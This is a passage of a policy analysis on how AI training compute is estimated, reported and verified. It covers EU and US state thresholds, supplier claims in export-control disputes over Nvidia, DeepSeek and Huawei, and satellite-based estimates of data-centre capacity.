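Reported increases in compute can also be hard to interpret because they may be concentrated in one stage of training. xAI said that much of the increase for Grok 4 was in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for reinforcement learning, then keeps pretraining the same for its next model and raises reinforcement learning to 100. It can truthfully announce a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, but its total training compute has less than doubled, from 110 to 200.

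### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times that much compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission, the EU's executive body, considers training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but the best measure available for now.

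A developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It must also keep records of how it estimated the compute, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission (2025) set out one estimation method based on hardware and another based on architecture in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. These are essentially the two formulas used for Llama above.

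The EU's 30% error margin is strict for outside estimates. An outsider who knew Llama's exact GPU-hours and assumed the usual utilisation of 30–50% would estimate between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the top of that range falls outside the EU's margin. A developer can easily meet the standard using its own logs, but a supplier's GPU count alone is far too imprecise to meet it.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count all the computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ covers only pretraining, so it would not quite match the total that must be reported.

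For a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, whether the law's extra duties apply can depend on whether the developer counts GPUs that only produced attempts. Beam's pretraining used a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If all of the roughly 10,500 GPUs in Reflection's four weeks of reinforcement learning count, and they averaged 12% utilisation, the total comes to just over 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting only the GPUs that updated the model gives about 4.5 × 10²⁴. The 12% is an assumption chosen to bring the total near the threshold, so this calculation is not evidence that Beam crossed it. But two honest engineers could look at the same logs and disagree about whether to notify the AI Office.

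The public doesn't see the compute figure. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but not their FLOP counts. The AI Office can demand a developer's documentation, and its full enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include supplying incorrect information in response to a request.

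It is uncertain how closely the AI Office will check developers' reports. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission will focus on whether those following the code keep to it, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

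### California and New York

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by counting only pretraining.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. None of these documents has to contain a FLOP figure, and each developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

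California's legislators also dropped third-party audits, which might have caught mistakes and which were part of earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and BillTrack50 puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million. The penalty would apply to a developer that passed the threshold and ignored its duties, since the law requires no compute report that a developer could falsify. The law does strengthen whistleblower protections, and an employee may be the person most likely to reveal that a developer has miscounted its compute.

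New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Like California's law, it relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but it adds a state office to oversee developers.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who receives the compute figure | AI Office | Nobody, as a matter of course | Apparently nobody, as a matter of course |
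| Whether the public sees it | No, only a list of models | No | No |
| Who could check it | AI Office, by demanding records | Attorney general, in an investigation | State office and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

### Reporting just below the line

The EU's error margin might make it easier for a developer to report that a model is slightly under the threshold when it is slightly over. If the true total is 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer reports 9.9 × 10²⁴, the true figure is only 26% higher than the reported one. The Commission presumably didn't intend the margin to be used this way, but it would struggle to prove that a developer had picked the low estimate on purpose.

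A developer in Europe whose model exceeds the compute threshold also has a legal alternative to misreporting the figure. It can argue that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

If many developers were understating their training compute, the reported figures would probably cluster just below each threshold. Outsiders can't check for this because so few developers publish a figure and the AI Office doesn't release the ones it receives.

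### Checking a developer's figure against its supplier's records

A regulator might independently check a developer's report against the records of the cloud company that rented out the machines. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. Supplier records might help verify both.

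No regulator appears to have announced using such records to check a developer's compute figure. The AI Office has had its full powers only since August 2026, so this isn't very surprising. The US Commerce Department proposed collecting similar information under an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. Its rule would have made American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers, but the department had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

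Such records could more easily show that a developer stayed below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP than that it crossed it. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours, even at an impossible 100% utilisation. OpenAI's figure for gpt-oss-120b is 2.1 million, so those hours alone could not have taken the model over the threshold in that format. At 30% utilisation, a developer would need about 9.4 million hours, so a bill for 5 million would not show whether a model had crossed the threshold. Even a bill for 20 million might cover several models and many failed experiments. A low bill from one cloud company would not rule out a crossing if the developer had also rented machines from another.

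## Supplier statements in disputes over export controls

Suppliers usually want their customers' training runs to sound big, but in April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted one to sound small. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him whether it would threaten American security if Chinese companies had the chips to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Huang replied that Mythos "was trained on fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China had plenty of the same capacity.

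Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was arguing against American limits on selling AI chips to China. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's Huang Says Mythos Shows Need for US-China AI Dialogue*, he had spent the past year pressing the Trump administration to relax them. In December 2025, the president agreed to let Nvidia ship the H200, one of its less advanced chips, to Chinese customers. If China can already train a model like Mythos, the remaining limits reduce Nvidia's sales without protecting anyone.

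Earlier in the same interview, Huang had more to gain from citing large numbers. In The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, he describes persuading component makers to expand by telling their chief executives how big the industry will be, and says Nvidia can cope if the next several years are "a trillion dollars in scale". Five months later, he congratulated OpenAI on a run with 100,000 GPUs. These remarks don't contradict each other, since Mythos may have needed much less compute than Astra. But a listener who heard only the sales talk would get a very different idea of how much hardware a leading model needs.

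### Whose chips trained Mythos

No figure from Anthropic is available to check Huang's remark. Anthropic's system card for Mythos describes the training data, web crawler and later stages of training in general terms, but does not name the chips used or give a chip count or FLOP total.

Much of the hardware was probably not Nvidia's. In the same month as the interview, Anthropic announced that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude", and called Amazon its primary training provider. When Patel told Huang that Claude had been trained on Google's TPUs, Huang didn't dispute it. The TheWhiteBox newsletter's *Mythos, Destroyer of Worlds* reports second-hand that the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that Mythos was trained on Trainium. Anthropic's IPO filing lists Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs but doesn't give the share of each, according to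 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The dates also make a large role for Nvidia less likely. Anthropic agreed to take up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia capacity in November 2025, and its staff were using an early version of Mythos by 24 February 2026. Even if Nvidia had delivered the first machines immediately, Anthropic would have had about three months to train on them. (It could have rented other Nvidia GPUs from a cloud company before that.)

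Huang was therefore quite possibly describing a competitor's chips, which wouldn't appear in Nvidia's shipping records. He may have heard something as an investor in Anthropic or he may have been guessing, but he didn't say which.

He has a point about the type of chip. Amazon specifies a peak of about 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic for Trainium2, two-thirds of the H100's peak. Outside estimates put Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip of 2025, at about 8 × 10¹⁴. If Anthropic trained Mythos on Trainium2, it used a chip whose peak speed Chinese chips can match.

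The amount is unclear, because "mundane" could mean almost anything. If Anthropic trained for 100 days at 35% utilisation, it would use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 100,000 Trainium2 chips, or 10²⁷ with the half million in Project Rainier. The larger total is hard to believe, because *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that most of Claude's Trainium2 chips were doing inference. To match the smaller run in the same time, a Chinese developer would need about 83,000 Huawei 910Cs, and to match the larger it would need about 420,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, the smaller run would require five months of Huawei's output and the larger would require two years.

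### Huang's case and the replies to it

Huang's argument doesn't depend on his being right about Mythos. He told Patel that export limits could keep China from dangerous capabilities only if China had no compute at all, and that China had already passed the relevant threshold. He said China had plenty of electricity, and even empty data centres with the power connected, and that a country with cheap power could make up for slow chips by using four or ten times as many. He added that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper, a chip generation that Chinese factories could roughly match.

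He also thought raw hardware mattered less than people suppose. By his account, better manufacturing improves chips by about 25% a year, while better algorithms can bring a tenfold gain, and China has half the world's AI researchers. Refusing to sell to China, he argued, gives Huawei a protected market to grow in. Chinese developers would then design their free models for Huawei's chips, giving the rest of the world a reason to buy those chips too. He wanted American customers to get Nvidia's newest products first, and American and Chinese researchers to agree on what AI should not be used for.

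Patel mainly replied that there is no threshold. He argued that more compute lets a developer train a better model sooner, and that because Anthropic had reached Mythos's level of capability first, it could hold the model back for a month while American companies repaired their software. He said compute also matters after training, because a million copies of an automated hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. He cited founders of Chinese AI companies who say that a lack of compute is what holds them back. He also asked how Nvidia's chips could be so much better than Huawei's if China would do equally well without them.

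Huang answered that customers take the best option they can get, and that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. When Patel pressed him, he said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" This is one of his more informative statements in the interview because it concedes his opponents' premise, and a concession deserves more trust than a claim that helps the speaker's case.

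In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi objected that as long as Nvidia can't meet demand, every chip it sells to China is one it doesn't sell to America. Huang had said earlier in the interview that demand exceeded supply. The tradeoff isn't quite one for one, since Nvidia makes its old and new chips by different processes, but they compete for some of the same parts. Zvi also thinks Huang was arguing in his own interest, though he considers Huang more careful with facts than Elon Musk.

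Some of Huang's numbers are hard to reconcile. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, he said, "Millions", and added that this was far more than Anthropic had. Anthropic reported over a million chips of one type that same month. Huang's figure is also at least ten times Kessler's for 2025, although they may have been counting different things. A 910C contains two dies, which are large pieces of silicon, so a count of dies is twice a count of finished chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips.

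A few minutes later, Huang claimed that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else in the world. If so, a training run that used 1% of American compute would need every AI chip in China. Patel had put the American advantage at ten to one, which would mean the run needed a tenth of China's chips. Huang probably did not choose his figure carefully, but it makes his claim that China has abundant compute much harder to believe.

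Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute. Its chief executive favours stricter controls and called the H200 decision a "mistake", according to NDTV Profit. A company that wants to keep chips from its Chinese competitors benefits if people think compute determines who wins. Anthropic hasn't disclosed Mythos's training compute, so both sides can assume whatever figure suits their argument.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its GPU-hours

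The argument over how much compute China needs began in earnest after the Hangzhou developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to its technical report, the model's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified for China to comply with the 2022 US export rules. It has the same peak 16-bit performance but slower links to other GPUs. The United States banned its sale to China in late 2023.

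DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the architecture formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of the GPU-hours. At the H800's peak, those hours would yield 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the implied utilisation is about 35%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak is about 17%, but neither figure is suspicious. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 GPUs, which would take 54 days to complete the pretraining hours. That matches its statement that pretraining took less than two months.

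Many people doubted DeepSeek's figure because Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11.1 times as many. But Meta's model also took about 11.6 times as much training compute, so DeepSeek got roughly the same amount of work out of each GPU-hour as Meta did. This took good engineering, since mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently and the H800 has slower links between GPUs. Most of the saving came from DeepSeek's choice of a model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

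The check can't settle whether DeepSeek used banned chips, which was Washington's main question. An H100 has the same peak speed as an H800, so the formula gives the same answer for both. The check also can't rule out that DeepSeek used more GPU-hours than it reported. Twice as many would imply 17% utilisation in 16-bit terms, which is poor but still better than Reflection's figure for Beam once lost time is counted.

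DeepSeek's report states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. DeepSeek later reported in a *Nature* paper that this step took about 147,000 H800-hours. That adds only 5% to the V3 figure, but it again leaves out much of the preparatory work, for which DeepSeek acknowledged using some A100s.

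The best-known rival figure is an estimate of all the GPUs available to DeepSeek, not just those used to train V3. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, 24 times the 2,048 that DeepSeek said it had used for V3. Both figures can be true, since a company can train a model on a fraction of its GPUs, but many readers concluded that either DeepSeek or SemiAnalysis must be lying. With 50,000 GPUs, V3's entire 2.788 million GPU-hours would take 56 hours.

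SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper GPUs included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and press accounts identified the other 30,000 as H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia could still legally sell in China. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak performance, so the whole fleet would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, roughly half the 50,000 that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had claimed on television. Only the 10,000 H100s, a fifth of the estimate, were chips that Nvidia had never been allowed to sell to China, and they are also the part of the estimate with the least public evidence.

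### What Nvidia and Congress said about DeepSeek

In January 2025, Nvidia called DeepSeek's hardware "fully export control compliant" and added that running such models requires large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Both statements served Nvidia's interests. In June, a State Department official whom Reuters did not name said that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and was helping China's military. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia was well placed to know about the H800s it had sold, but not about H100s that somebody else might have resold.

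The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) obtained internal records from Nvidia and described them in a letter of 28 January to the commerce secretary. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek achieve big gains in efficiency. As evidence, he quoted the phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and an internal boast that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800-hours.

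Both quotations almost exactly match the technical report that DeepSeek had published more than a year earlier. The sentence about GPU-hours is in the abstract, and the phrase about co-design is in the introduction, where DeepSeek praises its own work as "our" co-design. Somebody at Nvidia seems to have copied them into an internal document. They are therefore not independent evidence for the GPU-hours, and they don't show that Nvidia designed anything.

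The press did not preserve this distinction. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) presented the co-design phrase as Nvidia's own description. Both the article and Moolenaar credited Nvidia's help with improving R1, although the GPU-hours are for V3. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* also repeated the quotations.

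Moolenaar's allegation could still be true. Chip makers routinely help large customers, and he may have seen emails or meeting notes with much more detail. But the committee didn't attach the records, so readers have only his description of the help and two sentences that anyone could have taken from DeepSeek's report. His other examples were that Nvidia packaged DeepSeek's model for business customers and used R1 to write GPU code, both of which Nvidia had already announced on its website.

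Moolenaar acknowledged that no public information identified DeepSeek as a military contractor when Nvidia was working with it. He relied on later research, chiefly an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, based on Chinese procurement records. The records suggest that military hospitals and mobilisation offices use DeepSeek's models, and that the models have been tried for command and intelligence work. Such records are better evidence than an unnamed official's word because other researchers can look them up. But DeepSeek gives its models away, so an army can use them without DeepSeek's cooperation. In reply to the letter, Nvidia said that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military.

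The claims about Blackwell chips are harder to assess. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell its leading Blackwell chips to China. In December 2025, *The Information* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled ones. According to the report, the smugglers set up data centres outside China, let suppliers inspect them, and then took the servers apart and shipped them on. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the story and called it far-fetched, but promised to follow up any tip.

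In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would try to remove the traces. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. American intelligence agencies may well have good evidence, and would have good reason not to show it. But outsiders have little to go on beyond the official's general credibility, especially since officials were then arguing among themselves about how many chips to let China buy. The two anonymous reports also may not be independent, since the official could have been drawing on the same information as the journalists, or on their article.

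### Chinese models on Chinese chips

Chinese suppliers have the opposite incentive. Huawei wants customers to believe that its chips can replace Nvidia's, and the Chinese government wants to show that American controls have failed.

Huawei's most detailed claim is for Pangu Ultra, a model it described in April 2025. Its researchers reported 135 billion parameters, all active, and 13.2 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over three times DeepSeek-V3's. They said they used 8,192 Ascend chips at a utilisation of about 50%. If these were 910Bs, with a peak of roughly 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the run would have taken about 94 days.

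That is a reasonable length for a training run, so the account is at least coherent. Huawei both supplied the chips and developed the model, so it had direct access to the numbers. It disclosed more about Pangu Ultra than Nvidia or OpenAI has disclosed about Astra.

A smaller Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, shows how a claim about training on domestic chips could be true and still mislead. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued that the model's parameters were suspiciously similar to those of a model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer. Huawei denied having built on anyone else's model. If the group was right, Huawei's chips did only the later part of the training, and the earlier part ran on whatever chips Alibaba used. The evidence is too weak to settle the question, because the accusation is anonymous and statistical similarity between models can have other causes.

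Zhipu, a Beijing developer that the United States put on its trade blacklist in January 2025, announced a year later that it had trained the image generator GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware. The model has about 16 billion parameters. Zhipu's success is decent evidence that Huawei's chips and software work, but little evidence of whether they could handle a training run many times larger.

DeepSeek is the case both governments care about most. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips at the authorities' urging, had given up after repeated technical failures, and had then used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, Huawei announced that its systems supported the model. A developer can train a model on one company's hardware and run it on another's,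 so readers who took the announcement to mean that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei chips may have been wrong. DeepSeek does not appear to have fully disclosed what hardware it used to train V4.

Claims that a model was trained on Huawei chips are subject to selective reporting. A Chinese developer that succeeds will announce it, while one that tries and fails has good reason not to. A developer that used smuggled Nvidia chips would also have a reason to credit Huawei instead. The numbers reported for Pangu Ultra are at least consistent with each other, but there are no comparable numbers to check for V4.

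### Nvidia's statements about smuggling

In a call for stricter controls published in early 2025, Anthropic mentioned that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales", but customs officers in China and Hong Kong had reported catching people doing both, though with small numbers of chips.

Huang went further in May 2025, telling reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell rack weighs nearly two tons. That is too heavy to carry in luggage, but smugglers can ship eight-GPU servers as ordinary freight under false paperwork.

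There was already some evidence when he spoke. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use their equipment, and a minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. American cases followed:

- In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The scheme had run from October 2024 to May 2025.
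- In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that about $510 million of servers went in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, and that the men used dummy servers to fool inspectors. Supermicro itself was not charged.

If the second allegation is true, some of the largest known shipments were under way in the same weeks that Huang said there was no evidence of any. He may not have known, because Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and distributors and often doesn't know where a chip goes after the first buyer. In that case, "no evidence" meant only that Nvidia hadn't seen any, but much of the press reported it as if it were a finding.

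Even the $160 million in the Texas case would buy about 5,300 GPUs at an assumed $30,000 each, more than twice the number DeepSeek said it had used for V3.

Nvidia may be able to say more in future about where its chips are used. It disclosed in December 2025 that it had built software that can estimate which country a chip is operating in. The software is optional, so the customers most worth checking can decline to install it.

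### What governments can infer about military capability

Each side's factual claims support the policy it favours, so a government that accepts all of one side's claims will end up with that side's policy. Nvidia says that Huawei's output is enormous and that DeepSeek obtained its chips lawfully, which makes export controls look useless but not violated. American officials who favour controls say that Huawei's output is small and that DeepSeek's chips were smuggled, which makes controls look effective but in need of enforcement.

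On either account, DeepSeek-V3's training compute is modest enough that a Chinese developer can assemble the hardware from legal imports, illegal imports or Huawei. If Pangu Ultra's figures are right, Chinese chips can handle a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. A government planning its defences should therefore assume that China can train at this scale whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell. Huang's remarks about Mythos don't support the same assumption for 10²⁷ FLOP, because he gave no number and may not have known one.

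Training compute is a poor guide to what an army can do with AI. The military uses that Moolenaar listed involve running a finished model, which takes little hardware. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters occupy about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form and fit in the memory of one server with eight H200s. A military hospital could run the model on a machine that would not show up in satellite images or sales records. Large numbers of chips matter when an army wants to run many copies at once, as in Patel's example of a million hackers. In that case, the total number of chips in the country is more informative than the number used to train any one model.

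A supplier's assurances about military use are weaker still. Moolenaar quoted Huang as saying in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chips. Huang's reason was that no army would rely on technology its rival could cut off. This is a prediction about what China's military will want, which Nvidia's sales records can't confirm. The H200 rule does require exporters to certify that the chips won't go to military users, but Nvidia could certify this in good faith while knowing no more about the final user than it knew about DeepSeek.

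## Physical evidence from data centres and chip sales

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a large data centre usually removes that heat with outdoor equipment. Anyone with a good satellite picture can count this equipment. Outsiders can therefore roughly check a claimed number of GPUs without asking the supplier or the developer, but they can't tell from this what the GPUs were doing.

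### From a building to a chip count

Epoch AI does most of the public work of this kind. Its *Methodology* explains how its researchers first find a site, usually from news reports, company announcements, social media posts or existing databases. Sometimes they search by eye. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through pictures of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like ones they had already identified as Amazon's in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units and backup generators, and an electrical substation.

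Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, so they are good for dating when land was cleared and roofs went up. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Epoch AI then estimates each cooling unit's capacity in megawatts from its type, size and fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For example, a Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model predicts a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The amount of water the towers handle, according to the building's permit, converts to about 212 MW.

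Two formulas then lead from cooling to chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies, and the 1.14 allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The whole facility needs more power than the IT equipment alone, so Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. If one report gives a site 200 MW and another gives it 280 MW, both may be describing the same machines, the first by IT power and the second by facility power.

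Researchers often don't know which chips a data centre contains. In that case, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the chips it had bought about three months earlier.

American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. This provides a partial check, because operators often install enough generators to power the whole site, so their total capacity can indicate how much power the site will use. But the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup, and permits describe plans, which can change. Drones with thermal cameras can detect the heat from running equipment, and so show whether a site is operating, which permits and ordinary pictures can't.

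A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI could check its predictions against another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had adjusted the model using the same cases, so that range probably overstates the model's accuracy. It estimates more generally that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On that estimate, a site that appears to hold 100,000 GPUs has an 80% chance of holding between 71,000 and 140,000.

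Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building. It caught the mistake because a building of that size could not use that much power.

Satellite pictures alone would therefore be unlikely to reveal that a supplier had exaggerated a GPU count by 20%, but they would probably reveal a fivefold exaggeration.

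### Abilene and the claim about Astra

Jensen Huang's post about GPT-6 Astra left it unclear whether he was counting GPUs, two-GPU modules or racks. Electricity use is a much better way to tell which he meant than the wording of the post.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each of the campus's eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power, and the first held about 50,000 GPUs. Subtracting the 14% for other computing equipment leaves 1.8 kW per GPU, or 130 kW for a rack of 72. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a SpaceX stock-market filing that gives about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW for a cluster in Memphis. That is 137 kW per rack, so the 130 kW estimate is about right.

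| What "100,000" counts | GPUs | Racks | Power for the racks | IT power | Abilene buildings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 1,389 | 181 MW | 206 MW | 2 |
| Modules | 200,000 | 2,778 | 361 MW | 412 MW | 4 |
| Racks | 7.2 million | 100,000 | 13 GW | 14.8 GW | 144 |

The last reading, which PC Gamer printed in its text, is impossible. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the combined IT power of the 99 AI data centres it covers at 15.7 GW, and OpenAI would have needed 94% of that for one model. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's methodology, a number of "GB200 NVL72 chips" is normally a count of single GPUs.

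The other two readings depend on when OpenAI trained Astra. By Epoch AI's estimates, Abilene had this much IT power:

- 103 MW from 26 September 2025, when the first building was running
- 206 MW from 24 December 2025
- 412 MW from about 23 May 2026
- 618 MW by 10 September 2026

OpenAI has not published the dates of the run, but it released Astra on 3 September, so the last increase probably came too late to matter. Axios reported only that the GPUs were at OpenAI's "Stargate site in Texas". That site was presumably Abilene, because a second Stargate site 20 kilometres away had no computing power online on 8 July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

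The module reading cannot be right if OpenAI trained Astra before late May, because 200,000 GPUs would not have fitted. If OpenAI trained it later, they would have fitted only if the run used all four buildings. The power check therefore makes the module reading less likely but does not rule it out.

A run on 100,000 GPUs fits either period, but before late May, "more than 100,000" GPUs would have filled both buildings and left no spares. If OpenAI had kept spares at the rate Reflection did for Beam, it would have needed 112,500 GPUs and about 232 MW, more than the two buildings had. This suggests that the largest part of the run took place after the third and fourth buildings opened. In that case it lasted at most 103 days, and the high case for Astra's training compute, which assumed 150 days, falls from 2.6 × 10²⁷ to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. I don't put much weight on this, because some of the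 new hardware may have been working before May, and OpenAI may have been counting installed GPUs.

 

A data centre's capacity also limits how much compute a training run there can use. If OpenAI had run every GPU at Abilene in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation from the day the first building opened until Astra's release, it would have performed about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A much larger figure for a training run at this site alone would be hard to believe.

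The same dates may explain why Nvidia credited GPT-5.5 to a 100,000-GPU cluster while OpenAI's president called Astra the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Abilene's first two buildings together hold about 100,000 GPUs. If Nvidia meant those buildings, OpenAI could not have used more than that number there until the next buildings were ready.

This check is less independent of suppliers than it looks. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gave Abilene 0.6 GW of total facility power, on the view that four buildings were running. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the institute then went back to counting two buildings, which halved its figure to about 0.3 GW. (A corrected version of the April report has the new figure but still describes four buildings as operational.)

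The third and fourth buildings had looked complete from above on 24 March, except that fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. The best evidence about Abilene for the months that matter most is therefore a post by a supplier, Oracle. The post is fairly good evidence because Oracle had no obvious reason to make its flagship site look half as large as outsiders believed.

### Corrections at xAI's Colossus sites

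Outside observers twice corrected public claims about xAI's sites in Memphis. The first correction concerned gas turbines at Colossus 1, the cluster Nvidia had advertised in October 2024.

Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty*, reported that the city's utility was still working to meet xAI's initial requests for power when xAI announced a large expansion. xAI had brought its own generators, so an analyst who looked only at the grid connection would have underestimated how many GPUs xAI could run.

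In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, photographed 35 from the air. The mayor of Memphis responded that only 15 were running. The group returned with a thermal camera, and its images from 24 April showed more than 30 running, according to its *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The group represents opponents of xAI in court, so it wanted to find a high number, but others can count the turbines in its photographs.

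Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* put the capacity of all 35 turbines at 422 MW. Fifteen of average size would supply about 180 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site's 200,000 GPUs needed 278 MW of IT power at the time, or about 390 MW with cooling. The turbines that the mayor acknowledged could not have run that many GPUs without substantial grid power, but the turbines in the thermal pictures nearly could have. The evidence from the air pollution dispute therefore gives some support to xAI's GPU count.

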